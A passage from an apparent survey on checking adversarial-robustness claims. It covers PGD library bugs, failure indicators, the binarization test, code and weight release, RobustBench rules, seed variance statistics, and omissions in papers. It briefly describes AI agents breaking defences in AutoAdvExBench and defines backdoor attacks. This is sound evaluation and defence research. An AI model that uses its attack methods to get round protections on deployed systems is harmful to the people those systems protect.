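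Silent success had gone unnoticed in the PGD implementations of four popular Python libraries (Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks). They returned the last image on the attack's path, even if that image did not fool the model and an earlier one had. An author who used a standard library as intended could therefore report a robust accuracy that was too high.

Evaluators check the first two indicators on a few images before running the full attack, because an attack with useless gradients would waste computation. They then run the full attack, check the next three indicators, fix any problems, and rerun it on the affected images. If the attack still fails, they run it with no limit on ε. Choosing a new loss or building a better copy of the defence takes human judgement.

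Pintor and colleagues tested this procedure on 100 images per model. Defensive distillation is a training method that makes a network so confident that the computer can't calculate useful gradients. Attacking the network's raw scores instead of its probabilities lowered its robust accuracy from 95% to 1%. A k-winners-take-all network triggered four indicators. Averaging the gradient over 2,000 noisy copies of each image, running more steps and returning the best image lowered its robust accuracy from 67% to 9%. The network still triggered two indicators on some images after these repairs, so even 9% was probably too high. Neither an ordinary network nor a plain adversarially trained one, whose robust accuracy was 48%, triggered any indicators.

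The results on six other models are harder to interpret. Attacks with no limit on ε failed for two to five images out of ten on the five models from RobustBench, and for all ten on the sixth model. Pintor and colleagues concluded that all six evaluations were unreliable. An attack that fails without any limit certainly has a fault, but they did not show that a better attack would lower these models' accuracy at 8/255. Correcting the fault might reduce that accuracy by 20 points or by almost nothing.

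They also warn that a stronger attack may exist even when no indicator is triggered. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) reports a small experiment that recorded every step of 20-step PGD attacks on small networks that classify pictures of clothing. The average loss curves and the stability of the gradient directions looked much the same in adversarially trained models with substantially different robust accuracies. The number of steps before the model first gave a wrong answer separated them better. This suggests that a smooth loss curve can help show that an attack is making progress but doesn't measure how robust the model is.

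### The binarization test

A failed attack is hard to interpret because nobody knows whether there was an adversarial example to find. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) proposes modifying the defended model so that it is certain to have adversarial examples, then running the same attack that was used to evaluate the defense. If the attack can't find them, its failure on the original model is poor evidence of robustness.

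For each test image, the procedure is as follows:

1. Create random altered copies of the image. Some lie well inside the perturbation budget and others exactly at its edge.
2. Pass the original and all the copies through every layer of the defended network except the last, and record the outputs.
3. Train a new last layer to answer 0 for the original and the inner copies, and 1 for the copies at the edge. If it can't separate them perfectly, skip this image.
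4. Join the new layer to the unchanged earlier layers. The copies at the edge are now adversarial examples, because they are within the budget and the new model classifies them differently from the original image.
5. Run the paper's attack on the new model and record whether it finds any adversarial example.
6. Try about as many random changes as the attack made queries, to see how easy the task is.

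The test score is the share of images on which the attack succeeds at step 5, and a score of at least 0.95 passes. Keeping the earlier layers matters because gradient masking often arises there. The new layer's outputs are in the same range as the old layer's because some attacks fail when outputs are unusually large or small.

Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the original evaluations of 13 peer-reviewed defences, and 11 failed. Other researchers had already broken nine of those 11, and the test led to the first breaks of the other two.

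One of these two defences was a form of adversarial training guided by a teacher model. The attack used to evaluate it found a planted example for only 4% of images. The evaluation code had let the network's normalisation statistics change during the attack, so the network kept changing while the attack was running. Freezing the statistics and raising the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75 gave a perfect test score. The same changes reduced the defence's robust accuracy from 60.15% to 1% or less.

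The other defence used a detector, but its original evaluation attacked only the classifier. Zimmermann and colleagues use two versions of the test for such defences. In the regular version, the planted examples must get past the detector. An attack that ignores the detector can still pass this version if the detector rarely rejects anything in the new task. The inverted version therefore requires the attack to find planted examples that the detector flags. The original attack scored 0.26 on the regular version and 0.63 on the inverted one. An attack that took the detector into account scored 0.99 and lowered the defence's robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

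Two flawed evaluations passed the test. In one, the attack moved away from the model's predicted class instead of the correct class, so when the model was already wrong, the attack sometimes corrected its mistake. The test can't detect this error because the modified model always classifies the original image correctly. In the other, random changes found a planted example more than 75% of the time, so the test was too easy and couldn't distinguish a good attack from a bad one.

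Evaluators can make the test harder by using more inner copies, using fewer copies at the edge, or moving the decision boundary closer to the edge. Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with the hardest setting and easing it until the attack almost always succeeds, then comparing the attack with random search. Authors can make the test easy enough for almost any attack to pass, so a score of 1.0 means little unless the paper also reports the success rate of random search.

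A failed test doesn't prove that the defence is weak. Four of the improved attacks that broke these defences also failed the test, which suggests that even stronger attacks might exist. All 13 original evaluations were flawed, so we can tell from the 11 failures how often the test caught a bad evaluation, but not how often it would fail a good one. The test also has to be adapted for models that don't end in a linear layer, and adapting it may be impossible for some designs.

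### Checks in recent papers

Neither the indicators nor the binarization test seems to have become routine in 2025 and 2026, although the code for both is public. Some authors use simpler checks of their own, which can miss the problem they are meant to catch.

*Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) requires a language model's losses under single-step and ten-step attacks to differ by at most 0.10 nats, a unit of log loss. This excludes models that resist only the single-step attack. But if a model's gradients are masked, and so useless to the attacker, neither attack changes the loss much and the model passes easily. Among the models that pass and can still do a separate language task, the study selects the one whose loss rises least under the ten-step attack, which would also favour a model with masked gradients.

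*CITADEL* (2026), on detecting radio jamming in industrial networks, verifies convergence by running PGD with 10 and 100 steps, a more demanding comparison than doubling the iterations. The paper also states that all its losses are fully differentiable and treats this as ruling out gradient masking. That inference is too strong, because a differentiable network can still have near-zero or misleading gradients, as networks trained with defensive distillation did.

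*Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) measures how much gradients vary around an input and how far their direction changes during an attack. It uses these measurements to explain why some training methods produce more robust models than others. Unstable gradients can explain why PGD fails, but they are also a standard warning sign of gradient masking. Before crediting a model that has unstable gradients with robustness, authors should average the gradient over nearby inputs and try an attack that doesn't use gradients.

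## What has to be released so that others can test the claim?

Readers can apply the simpler sanity checks to the numbers in a paper, but the more demanding checks require the model itself. The binarization test reuses the defended network's layers, and most adaptive attacks use the network's gradients. Carlini and colleagues put releasing source code and pre-trained models in the top tier of their checklist because even a very careful evaluation can contain a subtle but fundamental flaw. Other people are much more likely to find such a flaw if they can run the defence.

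### Why the guidelines ask for both code and weights

A conference paper of about eight pages can rarely describe every detail of a defence, so Carlini and colleagues treat the code as the definitive account of the algorithm. Tramèr and colleagues agree that studying what the code does is often more useful than studying the paper's explanation of why the defence should work.

One of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues studied used three networks, random sampling and four scoring terms to rate each class, and its paper justified this with probability theory. They found its weaknesses by running the released code and models. Accuracy on MNIST fell below 50% when they tried a few thousand random changes. This was not evidence of a weakness to noise, because the model also gave wrong answers by chance 5–10% of the time when they ran it repeatedly on unaltered images. An attacker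 could therefore submit the same image until the model made a mistake. Only one of the four terms differed much between classes, and PGD aimed at that term brought accuracy below 5% on both MNIST and CIFAR-10.

Even a routine step in the code can affect results. In May 2022, Croce and colleagues corrected how RobustBench prepared ImageNet photographs for a test of robustness to blur, noise and similar damage. Their code had been resizing and cropping images that were already the right size, and the correction changed the order of the top two models.

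Outsiders who have the code but not the weights must retrain the model. Some groups can't afford this, and the others will get a different model from the paper's. Suppose a paper reports 55% robust accuracy, and an outsider trains a copy and measures 51%. The four-point gap could come from a better attack, from chance, or from a training setting that the outsider got wrong. If the outsider had tested the original weights instead, only the attack would differ from the paper's evaluation.

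The outsider could also create adversarial examples on the copy and try them on the original model, if people outside the project can query it. This is a weak test because, as Tramèr and colleagues point out, two networks with the same architecture can differ greatly internally if they started from different weights. In their experience, even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so such attacks usually can't disprove a claim of robust accuracy below about 50%.

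Carlini and colleagues want authors to release the exact model they evaluated, as far as the software for fast numerical computation permits. "The trained model" may not be specific enough, because in the experiment by Rice and colleagues, the best and last checkpoints from the same run differed by 8 points in robust accuracy.

### What a usable release contains

A release that lets an outsider start attacking within a day or so would have:

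- the exact weights behind the published results, including those of any detector or purifier
- an installation guide that gives the version of every library
- a one-line script that runs the complete defence on an input
- the code and settings for all the attacks, including those that failed
- the result of each attack on each test image, along with the altered images.

Authors can easily overlook the one-line script because they don't need it themselves. Carlini and colleagues note that authors run their defence on thousands of images and want the evaluation to be fast. A newcomer instead needs a simple version that is certain to be correct. The script should include every protective step, or outsiders may attack an incomplete defence without noticing. It should also call a function that outsiders can use in their own code, because a program that only prints a class gives them no gradients.

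Outsiders can check their installation by running the script on the unaltered test images and comparing the clean accuracy with the paper's. RobustBench has an automatic test that does this for its models on 10,000 images. Croce and colleagues warn that even clean accuracy on ImageNet can vary slightly with the library versions installed.

Attack code helps outsiders find out why a reported figure is too high. The bug in Sabre was in its evaluation code, so releasing only the defence would have hidden the cause.

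Under the 2019 checklist, authors should report the worst result over all attacks on each image, but they don't have to release the per-image results. They should release these too, because the totals for two attacks don't show whether both fooled the model on the same images. With the per-image results, anyone can add a new attack to the old ones and recalculate the robust accuracy.

Readers can use the altered images to check that an attack stayed within the perturbation budget. Such a check could have exposed the bug that let Zhang and colleagues exceed their budget tenfold. The images take little storage. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so 10,000 altered images contain about 31 million numbers and take up roughly 123 megabytes at 32-bit precision. Authors should not round the values to save space, since rounding can undo a successful attack.

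Detailed results are also useful when an evaluation has no obvious fault. Tramèr and colleagues saw no clear warning signs in one detector's evaluation, partly because its paper reported little beyond detection rates. They suggested that this lack of detail might itself be a warning sign.

### How often released code works

The best evidence on whether outsiders can use released code comes from the selection of defences for *AutoAdvExBench*, the benchmark that tests how well language models can break them. Its team started with ten years of papers from the preprint server arXiv and narrowed them down in stages:

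| Stage | Papers left |
|---|---|
| Papers collected | 612,495 |
| Possibly about adversarial machine learning, according to a simple text classifier | just over 10,000 |
| Possibly about defences, according to the language model GPT-4o | 1,652 |
| Certainly defences, with code, and different enough from one another | 211 |
| Code that the team could run | 46 |

Missing code was only one reason the number of papers fell from 1,652 to 211, so the drop does not measure how many authors share code. Some of the 1,652 papers were not about defences, because the team had told GPT-4o to include doubtful cases. Others did not link to any code. The team also removed near-duplicates by hand. Dozens of papers propose variants of adversarial training that differ in how they train the model but look the same to an attacker, so the benchmark needed only one or a few of them. *AutoAdvExBench* does not say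 how many papers were removed for each reason.

The drop from 211 to 46 is more informative, because all 211 papers had public code. The team could run the code for only 22% of them after trying each for a few hours. Most failures came from outdated libraries, missing dependency lists, or missing instructions for training a new model. Training instructions would have mattered much less if the authors had released their weights.

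The team stresses that it is not calling the other 165 papers wrong. In many cases, it failed to set up a working software environment. Someone determined to break one defence would spend more than a few hours on it, and code from 2026 should be easier to run than code written for an early version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library. The 22% may also be too low for papers on robust training, since the diversity filter removed many variants of adversarial training, which often use standard networks that are fairly easy to run.

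However, the team thanks many of the defences' authors for helping to get their code working correctly, so the public release was apparently not enough even for some of the 46. A "Yes" to a conference's question about code is therefore weak evidence that readers could test the defence. Clear code may also matter. The later version of *AutoAdvExBench* reports that AI agents broke 87% of defences rewritten as teaching exercises but only 37% of those in real research code, though the two sets contained different defences.

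Having no code at all is worse. Carlini and colleagues report that Athalye and colleagues spent five times as long re-implementing the ICLR 2018 defences as attacking them. Rebuilding a defence can also introduce mistakes, as when Athalye and colleagues accidentally weakened stochastic activation pruning. Access had improved by 2020, when Tramèr and colleagues could get the code for all thirteen defences they studied, either publicly or on request.

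### RobustBench's rules

RobustBench solves many of these problems for one class of models. It has a leaderboard and a collection of trained models called the Model Zoo. Even when authors publish their weights, small differences in architecture or in how the code scales pixel values can make models awkward to compare. The Model Zoo puts them in a common format, so anyone can load one with two lines of code and attack it.

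Croce and colleagues exclude three kinds of defence because they know of no standard test that works reliably on them:

- Models whose gradients are generally zero, for example because they round their inputs. Attackers then need weaker gradient-free methods or a substitute gradient designed for that model.
- Models that use randomness when they classify an image. The answer can change from one run to the next, so even the definition of robust accuracy is different.
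- Models that solve an optimisation problem for each input. Computing gradients through all the steps is very difficult or extremely expensive.

The leaderboard's maintainers admit that these rules may bias it, but they prefer reliable figures to accepting every defence, and they plan to relax the rules if better standard tests appear. The exclusions are reasonable for a leaderboard, but they leave out many of the defences that most need outside testing. ME-Net, which deletes random pixels, would not qualify, and neither would most diffusion-based purifiers. Researchers who propose such defences have to prepare a usable release themselves.

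To get a verified entry on the RobustBench leaderboard, authors need a public paper, which can be a preprint, and must share their model checkpoint with the maintainers, who then run AutoAttack on it independently. Authors who have run AutoAttack themselves can get a temporary entry without sharing the checkpoint, but RobustBench marks it as unverified and may remove it if they never share the checkpoint.

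Each entry has a data file that lists the architecture, the perturbation budget, the clean accuracy and any use of extra training data. The file also gives the robust accuracy reported in the original paper and the robust accuracy under AutoAttack. For a large network by Rice and colleagues, Croce and colleagues list these as 58% and 53.42%, so readers can see that the original figure was at least 4.6 points too high.

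To add a model to the Model Zoo, authors must also let RobustBench distribute the weights, by default under the permissive MIT licence, and supply a version that runs in PyTorch, a common machine-learning library. Authors who want to keep their weights private can email them to the maintainers and have the model listed only on the leaderboard. Its AutoAttack score is then as trustworthy as any other model's, but other researchers can't design an attack for it.

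Anyone who finds an attack that beats AutoAttack on a model listed on RobustBench can submit the result through a form on GitHub. A separate column of the leaderboard shows the lowest robust accuracy found by AutoAttack or any other evaluation. Some authors have submitted such results for their own models. An earlier site, robust-ml.org, relied entirely on outside evaluations, but Croce and colleagues found that people did not submit them often enough. RobustBench avoids this dependence by giving every model a standard test first.

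In May 2026, the Model Zoo had 206 entries, 165 for norm-bounded changes and the rest for common corruptions such as fog. It had 89 entries in 2021. The 2026 total includes a few undefended networks and counts some models more than once because they appear in several tests. The leaderboard is slightly larger.

Updates have slowed, however. As of May 2026, the latest release was still version 1.1.1, from April 2025, and its newest models came from 2024 papers. As of August 2025, Croce and colleagues had not changed the code since the end of March, although the project remained open to contributions. The collection is still a good source of baselines, but a 2026 model that beats its best CIFAR-10 model (73.71% at ε = 8/255) has not necessarily beaten the best one available.

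### Objections to release

Some authors can't publish their training data because it belongs to a company or contains private records. Others can still run attacks to check the reported robust accuracy if they have the model and some test images. It is harder for them to check whether a new training method caused the improvement, because they would have to train models with and without the method. The authors could help by also training a model on public data and releasing that model.

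Weights can reveal something about the training data too. In a membership inference attack, someone tries to work out whether a particular image was in the training set. A simple rule is to guess "yes" whenever the model classifies the image correctly. If half the images tested come from the training set, the share of correct guesses is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}A_{\text{train}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 - A_{\text{test}}\right) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\left(A_{\text{train}} - A_{\text{test}}\right)$$

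where A is the model's accuracy on training or test images. A model that gets 80% of training images and 50% of test images right would allow 65% correct guesses, compared with 50% for tossing a coin. Croce and colleagues tried this kind of attack on robust models, using adversarial versions of the images. Some models leaked more than an ordinary network and some less, and using the model's confidence as well did not help the attacker much.

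This is a good reason to withhold a model trained on medical records, but not one trained on CIFAR-10, which is already public. Keeping the weights secret also gives only partial protection if the model is available online, because the simple rule needs only the model's outputs.

A more common problem is the time it takes to clean up code, write instructions and answer emails, especially when the release may help someone break the defence. But the authors already have the weights and know how the code works, whereas every outside group would have to retrain the model and rewrite the code. The case for releasing weights is stronger when training is expensive, since fewer people can repeat it. Authors can't reasonably be expected to update their code for years as libraries change, but recording the exact versions they used takes little effort and would have addressed one of the main causes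 of failure in the *AutoAdvExBench* selection.

The last worry is misuse, because criminals could practise on a released model before attacking a real system. Attacks on a CIFAR-10 classifier put nobody at risk, but a company that protects customers with its malware detector has reason to be careful. But if its paper claims white-box robustness, the detector should withstand attackers who have the weights. Refusing to release them for fear of attack therefore suggests that the authors do not trust their result.

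A paper that claims only black-box robustness can keep the model's weights secret without contradicting its claim. But weights are a poor secret under the 2019 guidelines, which require that the defender can easily replace a secret after a leak, because replacing weights means training the model again. A company that withholds its weights could instead release a similar research model, or give the real one to a few outside testers who agree to report any weakness privately first. Before submitting their paper, Tramèr and colleagues contacted the developers of all thirteen defences they attacked and offered them attack code or adversarial examples so that they could check the results.

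## How many training runs should a paper report?

A released checkpoint lets outsiders test one model, but papers on robust training usually claim that a method tends to produce more robust models than its rivals. To judge that claim, readers need to know how much the results vary between runs of the same training. Three runs of each method are usually enough to support a lead of one percentage point in robust accuracy. Leads of a few tenths of a point, which are common among the best methods, can require ten or more runs of each.

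### What a seed changes

A seed typically sets the initial weights, the order of the training images, the random crops and flips, and, in adversarial training, the starting points of the attack. Authors should list which of these they varied, because a group that reshuffles the data but always starts from the same weights may underestimate how much results vary. Seed numbers alone aren't enough to repeat a run. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) found that adding monitoring code to a training program changed which seeds failed, because the code disturbed the sequence of random numbers.

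Runs that differ only in their seed all use the same hyperparameters. *We need to talk about random seeds* (2022) argues that such runs are a small, biased sample of what a method can produce. This matters in adversarial training because, as Pang and colleagues found, robust accuracy depends heavily on settings such as weight decay. In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues found that varying more sources of randomness at once brought a low-compute comparison closer to the ideal one, which needs 51 times as much compute. Authors with enough compute for five runs could therefore change the split between training and validation images as well as the seed.

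### Training runs, test images and attacks

Robust accuracy also depends on which images happen to be in the test set. If a model's robust accuracy is p on n images, the standard error from sampling those images is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At 55% robust accuracy, the standard error from sampling test images is 0.5 percentage points on 10,000 images, 0.7 on the 5,000 ImageNet images that RobustBench uses, and 1.6 on 1,000 images. Extra training runs tested on the same images don't reduce this error.

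Variation between runs is a different quantity, although it also depends on the test set. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained 60,000 ordinary CIFAR-10 networks that differed only in their seeds. Their test accuracies had a standard deviation of 0.15 points, but Jordan estimated that the variance would be about 20 times smaller on unlimited similar images. The networks were about equally good but made mistakes on different borderline images. The quarter of runs that did best on one half of the test set were only 0.02 points better than average on the other half, so picking a lucky seed gains almost nothing on new images. Jordan found that this does not hold when training is unstable, and instability is a concern with some robust training methods.

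The attack also adds randomness, though usually very little. Croce and colleagues ran AutoAttack with four seeds on each of four fixed models and got standard deviations of at most 0.018 points. A single attack can vary more. *Square Attack* (2019) reports ten repeats on one adversarially trained MNIST model, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points for ℓ∞ changes and 1.4 for ℓ2 changes.

Authors should average over training runs but take the worst case over attack runs, since an attacker can try again and keep whatever works. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026), which studies agents that must reach their goals while an attacker alters what they observe, does both. It reports a standard deviation over three training seeds and the lowest success rate over five random starts of PGD. The extra starts lowered the success rate by 3 to 8 points. Averaging over the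 five starts would have hidden most of that drop, and showing their spread as an error bar would have wrongly suggested that it described the training method.

### What the ± means

Suppose three runs of a method have robust accuracies of 54.7%, 55.0% and 55.3%. A paper could truthfully summarise them in any of these ways:

| Summary | Meaning of the ± |
|---|---|
| 55.0 ± 0.30 | Sample standard deviation, which divides by n − 1 |
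| 55.0 ± 0.24 | Standard deviation that divides by n |
| 55.0 ± 0.17 | Standard error of the mean |
| 55.0 ± 0.75 | 95% confidence interval for the mean |

The last figure is over four times the standard error because three runs give a poor estimate of the spread. The formula, as *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (2026) states it for its own training seeds, is

$$\bar z \pm t_{0.975,\,n-1}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt n}$$

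where z̄ is the mean, s the sample standard deviation, and t a multiplier that is 4.30 for three runs and 2.26 for ten. Papers sometimes leave readers guessing. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) calls the same bracketed numbers variances in a table caption and standard deviations in the text. With so few runs, it is simplest to print every result.

Readers also need to know how the authors chose the checkpoint within each run, because robust accuracy can fall late in training, as Rice and colleagues found. *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) keeps the checkpoint with the highest accuracy under ten-step PGD on images held out from the training set. Choosing the best checkpoint on the test images would inflate the result. *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) reports both the best and the final checkpoint, which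 shows whether a method needs early stopping.

Training several models and reporting only the best inflates the result. If results follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, the best of five runs will on average be 0.35 points above the mean. Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, trained two models for each setting and kept the one that did better on validation images. They disclosed this and did it for every setting, so comparisons within their paper are fair. A comparison with another group's single run would need to allow for this selection.

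A complete entry for the invented method could read:

> Robust accuracy was 55.0 ± 0.3% (mean and sample standard deviation of three training runs: 54.7%, 55.0% and 55.3%). Each run had its own initial weights, data order and attack starting points. For each run, we kept the checkpoint with the highest PGD-10 accuracy on 1,000 held-out training images and ran AutoAttack on it once, using all 10,000 test images. We trained no other models with these settings.

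### How large a lead has to be

Now suppose that a rival method also has three runs and the same standard deviation of 0.3 points. These inputs are illustrative. In a two-sided t-test at the 5% level, a lead counts as significant if it exceeds

$$t_{0.975,\,2n-2}\; s\,\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}} \;=\; 2.78 \times 0.3 \times \sqrt{\frac{2}{3}} \;\approx\; 0.68 \text{ points}$$

With the same standard deviation and other numbers of runs, the threshold is as follows:

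| Runs per method | Smallest significant lead |
|---|---|
| 1 | No test possible |
| 2 | 1.29 points |
| 3 | 0.68 points |
| 5 | 0.44 points |
| 10 | 0.28 points |

Going from two runs to three helps far more than going from five to six. A method whose true lead equals the threshold will pass the test only about half the time. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, advise reinforcement learning researchers to plan for this when choosing the number of runs. In the example, three runs per method give an 80% chance of detecting a true lead of about 0.9 points.

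A lead that fails the test may still be real. *Adaptive Observation Control for Active Visual Recognition* (2026) compared two versions of an image-recognition system over three seeds and found a difference of 0.10 points, with a 95% interval from −0.62 to 0.82. It rightly concluded that three seeds did not show that the versions were equally good.

### Measured variation and claimed leads

Pan and Yao provide the most useful recent measurements. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with more than twenty methods, using three seeds for each. Most of these were fast methods, which save time by training against a single-step attack. *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training* (2023) repeated plain adversarial training five times, and Gowal and colleagues did so ten times with a larger network, a WideResNet-28-10.

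| Method | Network | Attack | Runs | Robust accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | WideResNet-28-10 | AutoAttack's two APGD attacks plus MultiTargeted | 10 | 50.80 ± 0.23% | Gowal and colleagues |
| Plain adversarial training | ResNet-18 | PGD, 100 steps | 5 | 52.6 ± 0.18% | *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification* |
| NuAT | ResNet-18 | AutoAttack | 3 | 50.10 ± 0.18% | Pan and Yao |
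| LIET | ResNet-18 | AutoAttack | 3 | 49.99 ± 0.15% | Pan and Yao |
| FGSM-PGI | ResNet-18 | AutoAttack | 3 | 49.89 ± 0.08% | Pan and Yao |
| FGSM-RS | ResNet-18 | AutoAttack | 3 | 43.09 ± 5.33% | Pan and Yao |
| ELLE | ResNet-18 | AutoAttack | 3 | 32.46 ± 25.27% | Pan and Yao |

For stable methods, the standard deviation is about 0.1 to 0.25 points, so the illustrative 0.3 was slightly too high. These runs still aren't enough to rank NuAT, LIET and FGSM-PGI. NuAT leads LIET by 0.11 points, but ranking it higher would require a lead of nearly 0.4. The self-distillation method beat plain adversarial training by 2.3 points over five runs each, about ten times the lead it needed, though this was measured under PGD, not AutoAttack.

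Pan later proposed a fast method that scored 50.45 ± 0.20% over four runs, and claimed that it led LIET by 0.46 points and NuAT by 0.35. A t-test that allows for unequal variances gives a p-value of about 0.02 for the first lead and 0.06 for the second. The method is probably better than LIET on this benchmark, but it would take more runs to tell whether it is also better than NuAT.

Leaderboards seldom show how much scores vary between training runs. On RobustBench, two CIFAR-10 models with the same WideResNet-28-10 architecture, each trained with 20 million synthetic images, score 67.73% and 67.31%, without error bars. If each method varied by 0.25 points from run to run, as Gowal and colleagues found with extra data (assuming their ± is a standard deviation), two equally good methods would differ by at least 0.42 points nearly one time in four.

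*On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (Le and Cao, 2026) reports a far larger figure. Ten MNIST networks with almost identical clean accuracy had a standard deviation of 28.9 points in certified robustness, the share of images on which a program can prove that no adversarial example exists within the budget. But the networks had ordinary training, not robust training, and the test covered only 100 images at a budget where the average certified share was falling steeply. Results from adversarial training may not vary this much.

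### When some runs collapse

The large standard deviations for ELLE and FGSM-RS point to a different problem, catastrophic overfitting, in which a model trained with a fast method suddenly loses its robustness to PGD. This sometimes happens with fast methods, and it ruined the FGSM-trained models in *Fast is better than free*. Without a safeguard, Pan's method reached about 50.7% in two runs and collapsed in the other two, so the mean of 29.1% doesn't describe any of the four. Papers on such methods should report the result of each run and the number of failures.

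A few successful runs don't rule out failures. If none of n runs collapses, the failure rate could still be as high as

$$1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

at 95% confidence. Pan's safeguarded method had no collapses in four runs, and he points out that this is consistent with a failure rate of up to 53%. It would take 29 successful runs to bring the limit below 10%.

Checkpoint selection may not catch a failed run. One of Pan's collapsed models kept a high PGD accuracy on validation images even though it had lost its robustness on the test images. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) describes a similar mismatch in some TRADES runs and suggests gradient masking as the cause. Authors should therefore apply the full test attack to every training run, not only the one that looks best.

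### The cost objection

Adversarial training takes much more compute than ordinary training, so tripling the number of runs is a serious expense for some groups, though it is manageable for small networks. In Pan and Yao's benchmark, one run of plain adversarial training on CIFAR-10 took just under two hours of GPU time. Testing can take longer than training. Croce and colleagues needed 11.8 hours on one GPU to run AutoAttack on a WideResNet-28-10.

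Authors can save time on the test attack if they choose the shortcut carefully. Pan found that running only two of AutoAttack's four attacks changed his results by at most 0.02 points. Testing with PGD alone is riskier. In Pan and Yao's benchmark, LIET beat NuAT by 1.3 points under 50-step PGD but had no lead under AutoAttack.

Another way to limit the number of runs is to repeat only the comparison on which the main claim depends. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026), on making open models hard to retrain for harmful purposes, reran two settings in which its method, BECON, had lost to a rival called RepNoise with one seed. With three seeds per setting, RepNoise won only with the original seed. On average, BECON was ahead in one setting and about level with RepNoise in the other. However, the paper chose these settings because BECON had lost there. Authors should also repeat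 the comparisons they won, and preferably choose which ones to repeat before they see any results.

Repeating training runs takes less computation with a smaller network. According to *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (2023), a WideResNet-70-16 needs more than seven times as much computation per image as a WideResNet-28-10. A group could train the small network five times with each method and the large one once. The small runs would show whether the method helps at that size, but results that are stable on one task may vary more between runs on a harder one. NuAT's standard deviation rose from 0.18 points on CIFAR-10 to 3.29 on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and its robust accuracy there was only 14.41%.

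Comparing two models image by image costs nothing extra. Let b be the number of test images that only model A gets right under attack, and c the number that only model B gets right. The lead and its standard error are

$$\hat d = \frac{b-c}{n}, \qquad \mathrm{SE}(\hat d) = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

Suppose A scores 55.5% and B scores 55.0% on the same 10,000 images. If we treated the two results as independent, the standard error of the difference would be 0.70 points and the lead would not be significant. But if only A is right on 325 images and only B is right on 275, the standard error is 0.24 points and the lead is barely significant. Pan found that robust models tend to succeed on the same images, so comparing them image by image often gives a smaller standard error. But this compares only two checkpoints, and another run of A might still score lower than another run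 of B.

For the largest models, the budget may allow only one training run. The model at the top of RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard, from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), used 300 million synthetic images. One run is enough to report that checkpoint's score under AutoAttack, but a claim that the training method beats another needs several seeds. A paper with a single run should put "n = 1" beside the result and limit its claim to the checkpoint. *Adversarial Example Games* (2020) did something close to this by stating that its computing budget had allowed only one robust model per architecture.

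## Which items do papers leave out?

Nobody appears to have published a systematic audit of robust-training papers against the 2019 robustness guidelines, so there are no reliable figures for how often these papers omit an adaptive attack, a sanity check or repeated training runs. The closest evidence comes from a conference form that covers all of machine learning, a review of defences against a different kind of attack, and a few individual papers.

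Omissions are also hard to count. Some authors leave an item out, some mark it "not applicable", and some tick it but give a justification that doesn't support the tick. An audit that records only whether an item is present will count the last group as compliant.

### Authors' own answers at NeurIPS 2019

Pineau and colleagues counted the checklist answers that authors gave about their own submissions to NeurIPS 2019. The sample covers every field at the conference, not only robustness. Authors said they clearly described the method in 97% of submissions, described how they ran their experiments in 89%, and defined the measures they reported in 87%. They marked error bars "not applicable" in 36%.

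Most of these authors must have run experiments. Since 89% of submissions described how they ran experiments and 36% called error bars inapplicable, at least 25% did both. Some may have had a good reason, such as an algorithm with no randomness or a small demonstration in a theory paper. These reasons don't apply to papers on robust training, where the training is random and the test set is finite.

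About 40% of authors said they had supplied code with their submission. Pineau and colleagues found that at least one reviewer confirmed this for 71.5% of those papers, or about 29% of all submissions. For the other papers in that 40%, either the authors gave a wrong answer or the reviewers overlooked the code.

The share of papers missing code also depends on when you measure it. NeurIPS expected code only from accepted papers, and 74.4% of them had it by the final deadline. At ICML in 2019, the share with code also rose, from 36% of submissions to 67% of final papers.

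Reviewers often do not look at the code that papers supply. NeurIPS reviewers reported 5,298 times that a paper came with code, but only 2,255 times that they had looked at it. They were even less likely to notice a mistake in an attack than these figures suggest, since looking at code is not the same as checking it. Pineau and colleagues leave open how accurately authors answered the checklist.

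### A review of 183 backdoor defences

A closer comparison comes from research on backdoor attacks. In a backdoor attack, someone tampers with a model or its training data so that the model misbehaves when an input contains a particular trigger, such as a small pattern in the corner of an image. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers that propose defences against these attacks. They took 181 from nine leading AI and security conferences between 2018 and 2025, and added two popular defences from elsewhere. They recorded by hand what each paper reported.

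| Item | Share of papers that include it |
|---|---|
| Source code | about 80% |
| Test against an adaptive attacker | about 58% |
| Clean accuracy | about 48% at AI conferences, 39% at security conferences |
| Test on ImageNet-1K, a large collection of photographs | about 20% |
| Running time of the defence | about 5% |
| How noticeable the attack is | 9 of 183 papers |

Authors in this field share code more often than they test against an attacker who knows the defence. The review's introduction says that such tests "almost never" happen, but its own count of 58% contradicts this and is more reliable.

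Some gaps in the table are reasonable. Some defences only detect whether a model contains a backdoor and leave the model unchanged, so its clean accuracy may not be relevant. A paper that tests many different attacks has less need to measure how noticeable each one is.

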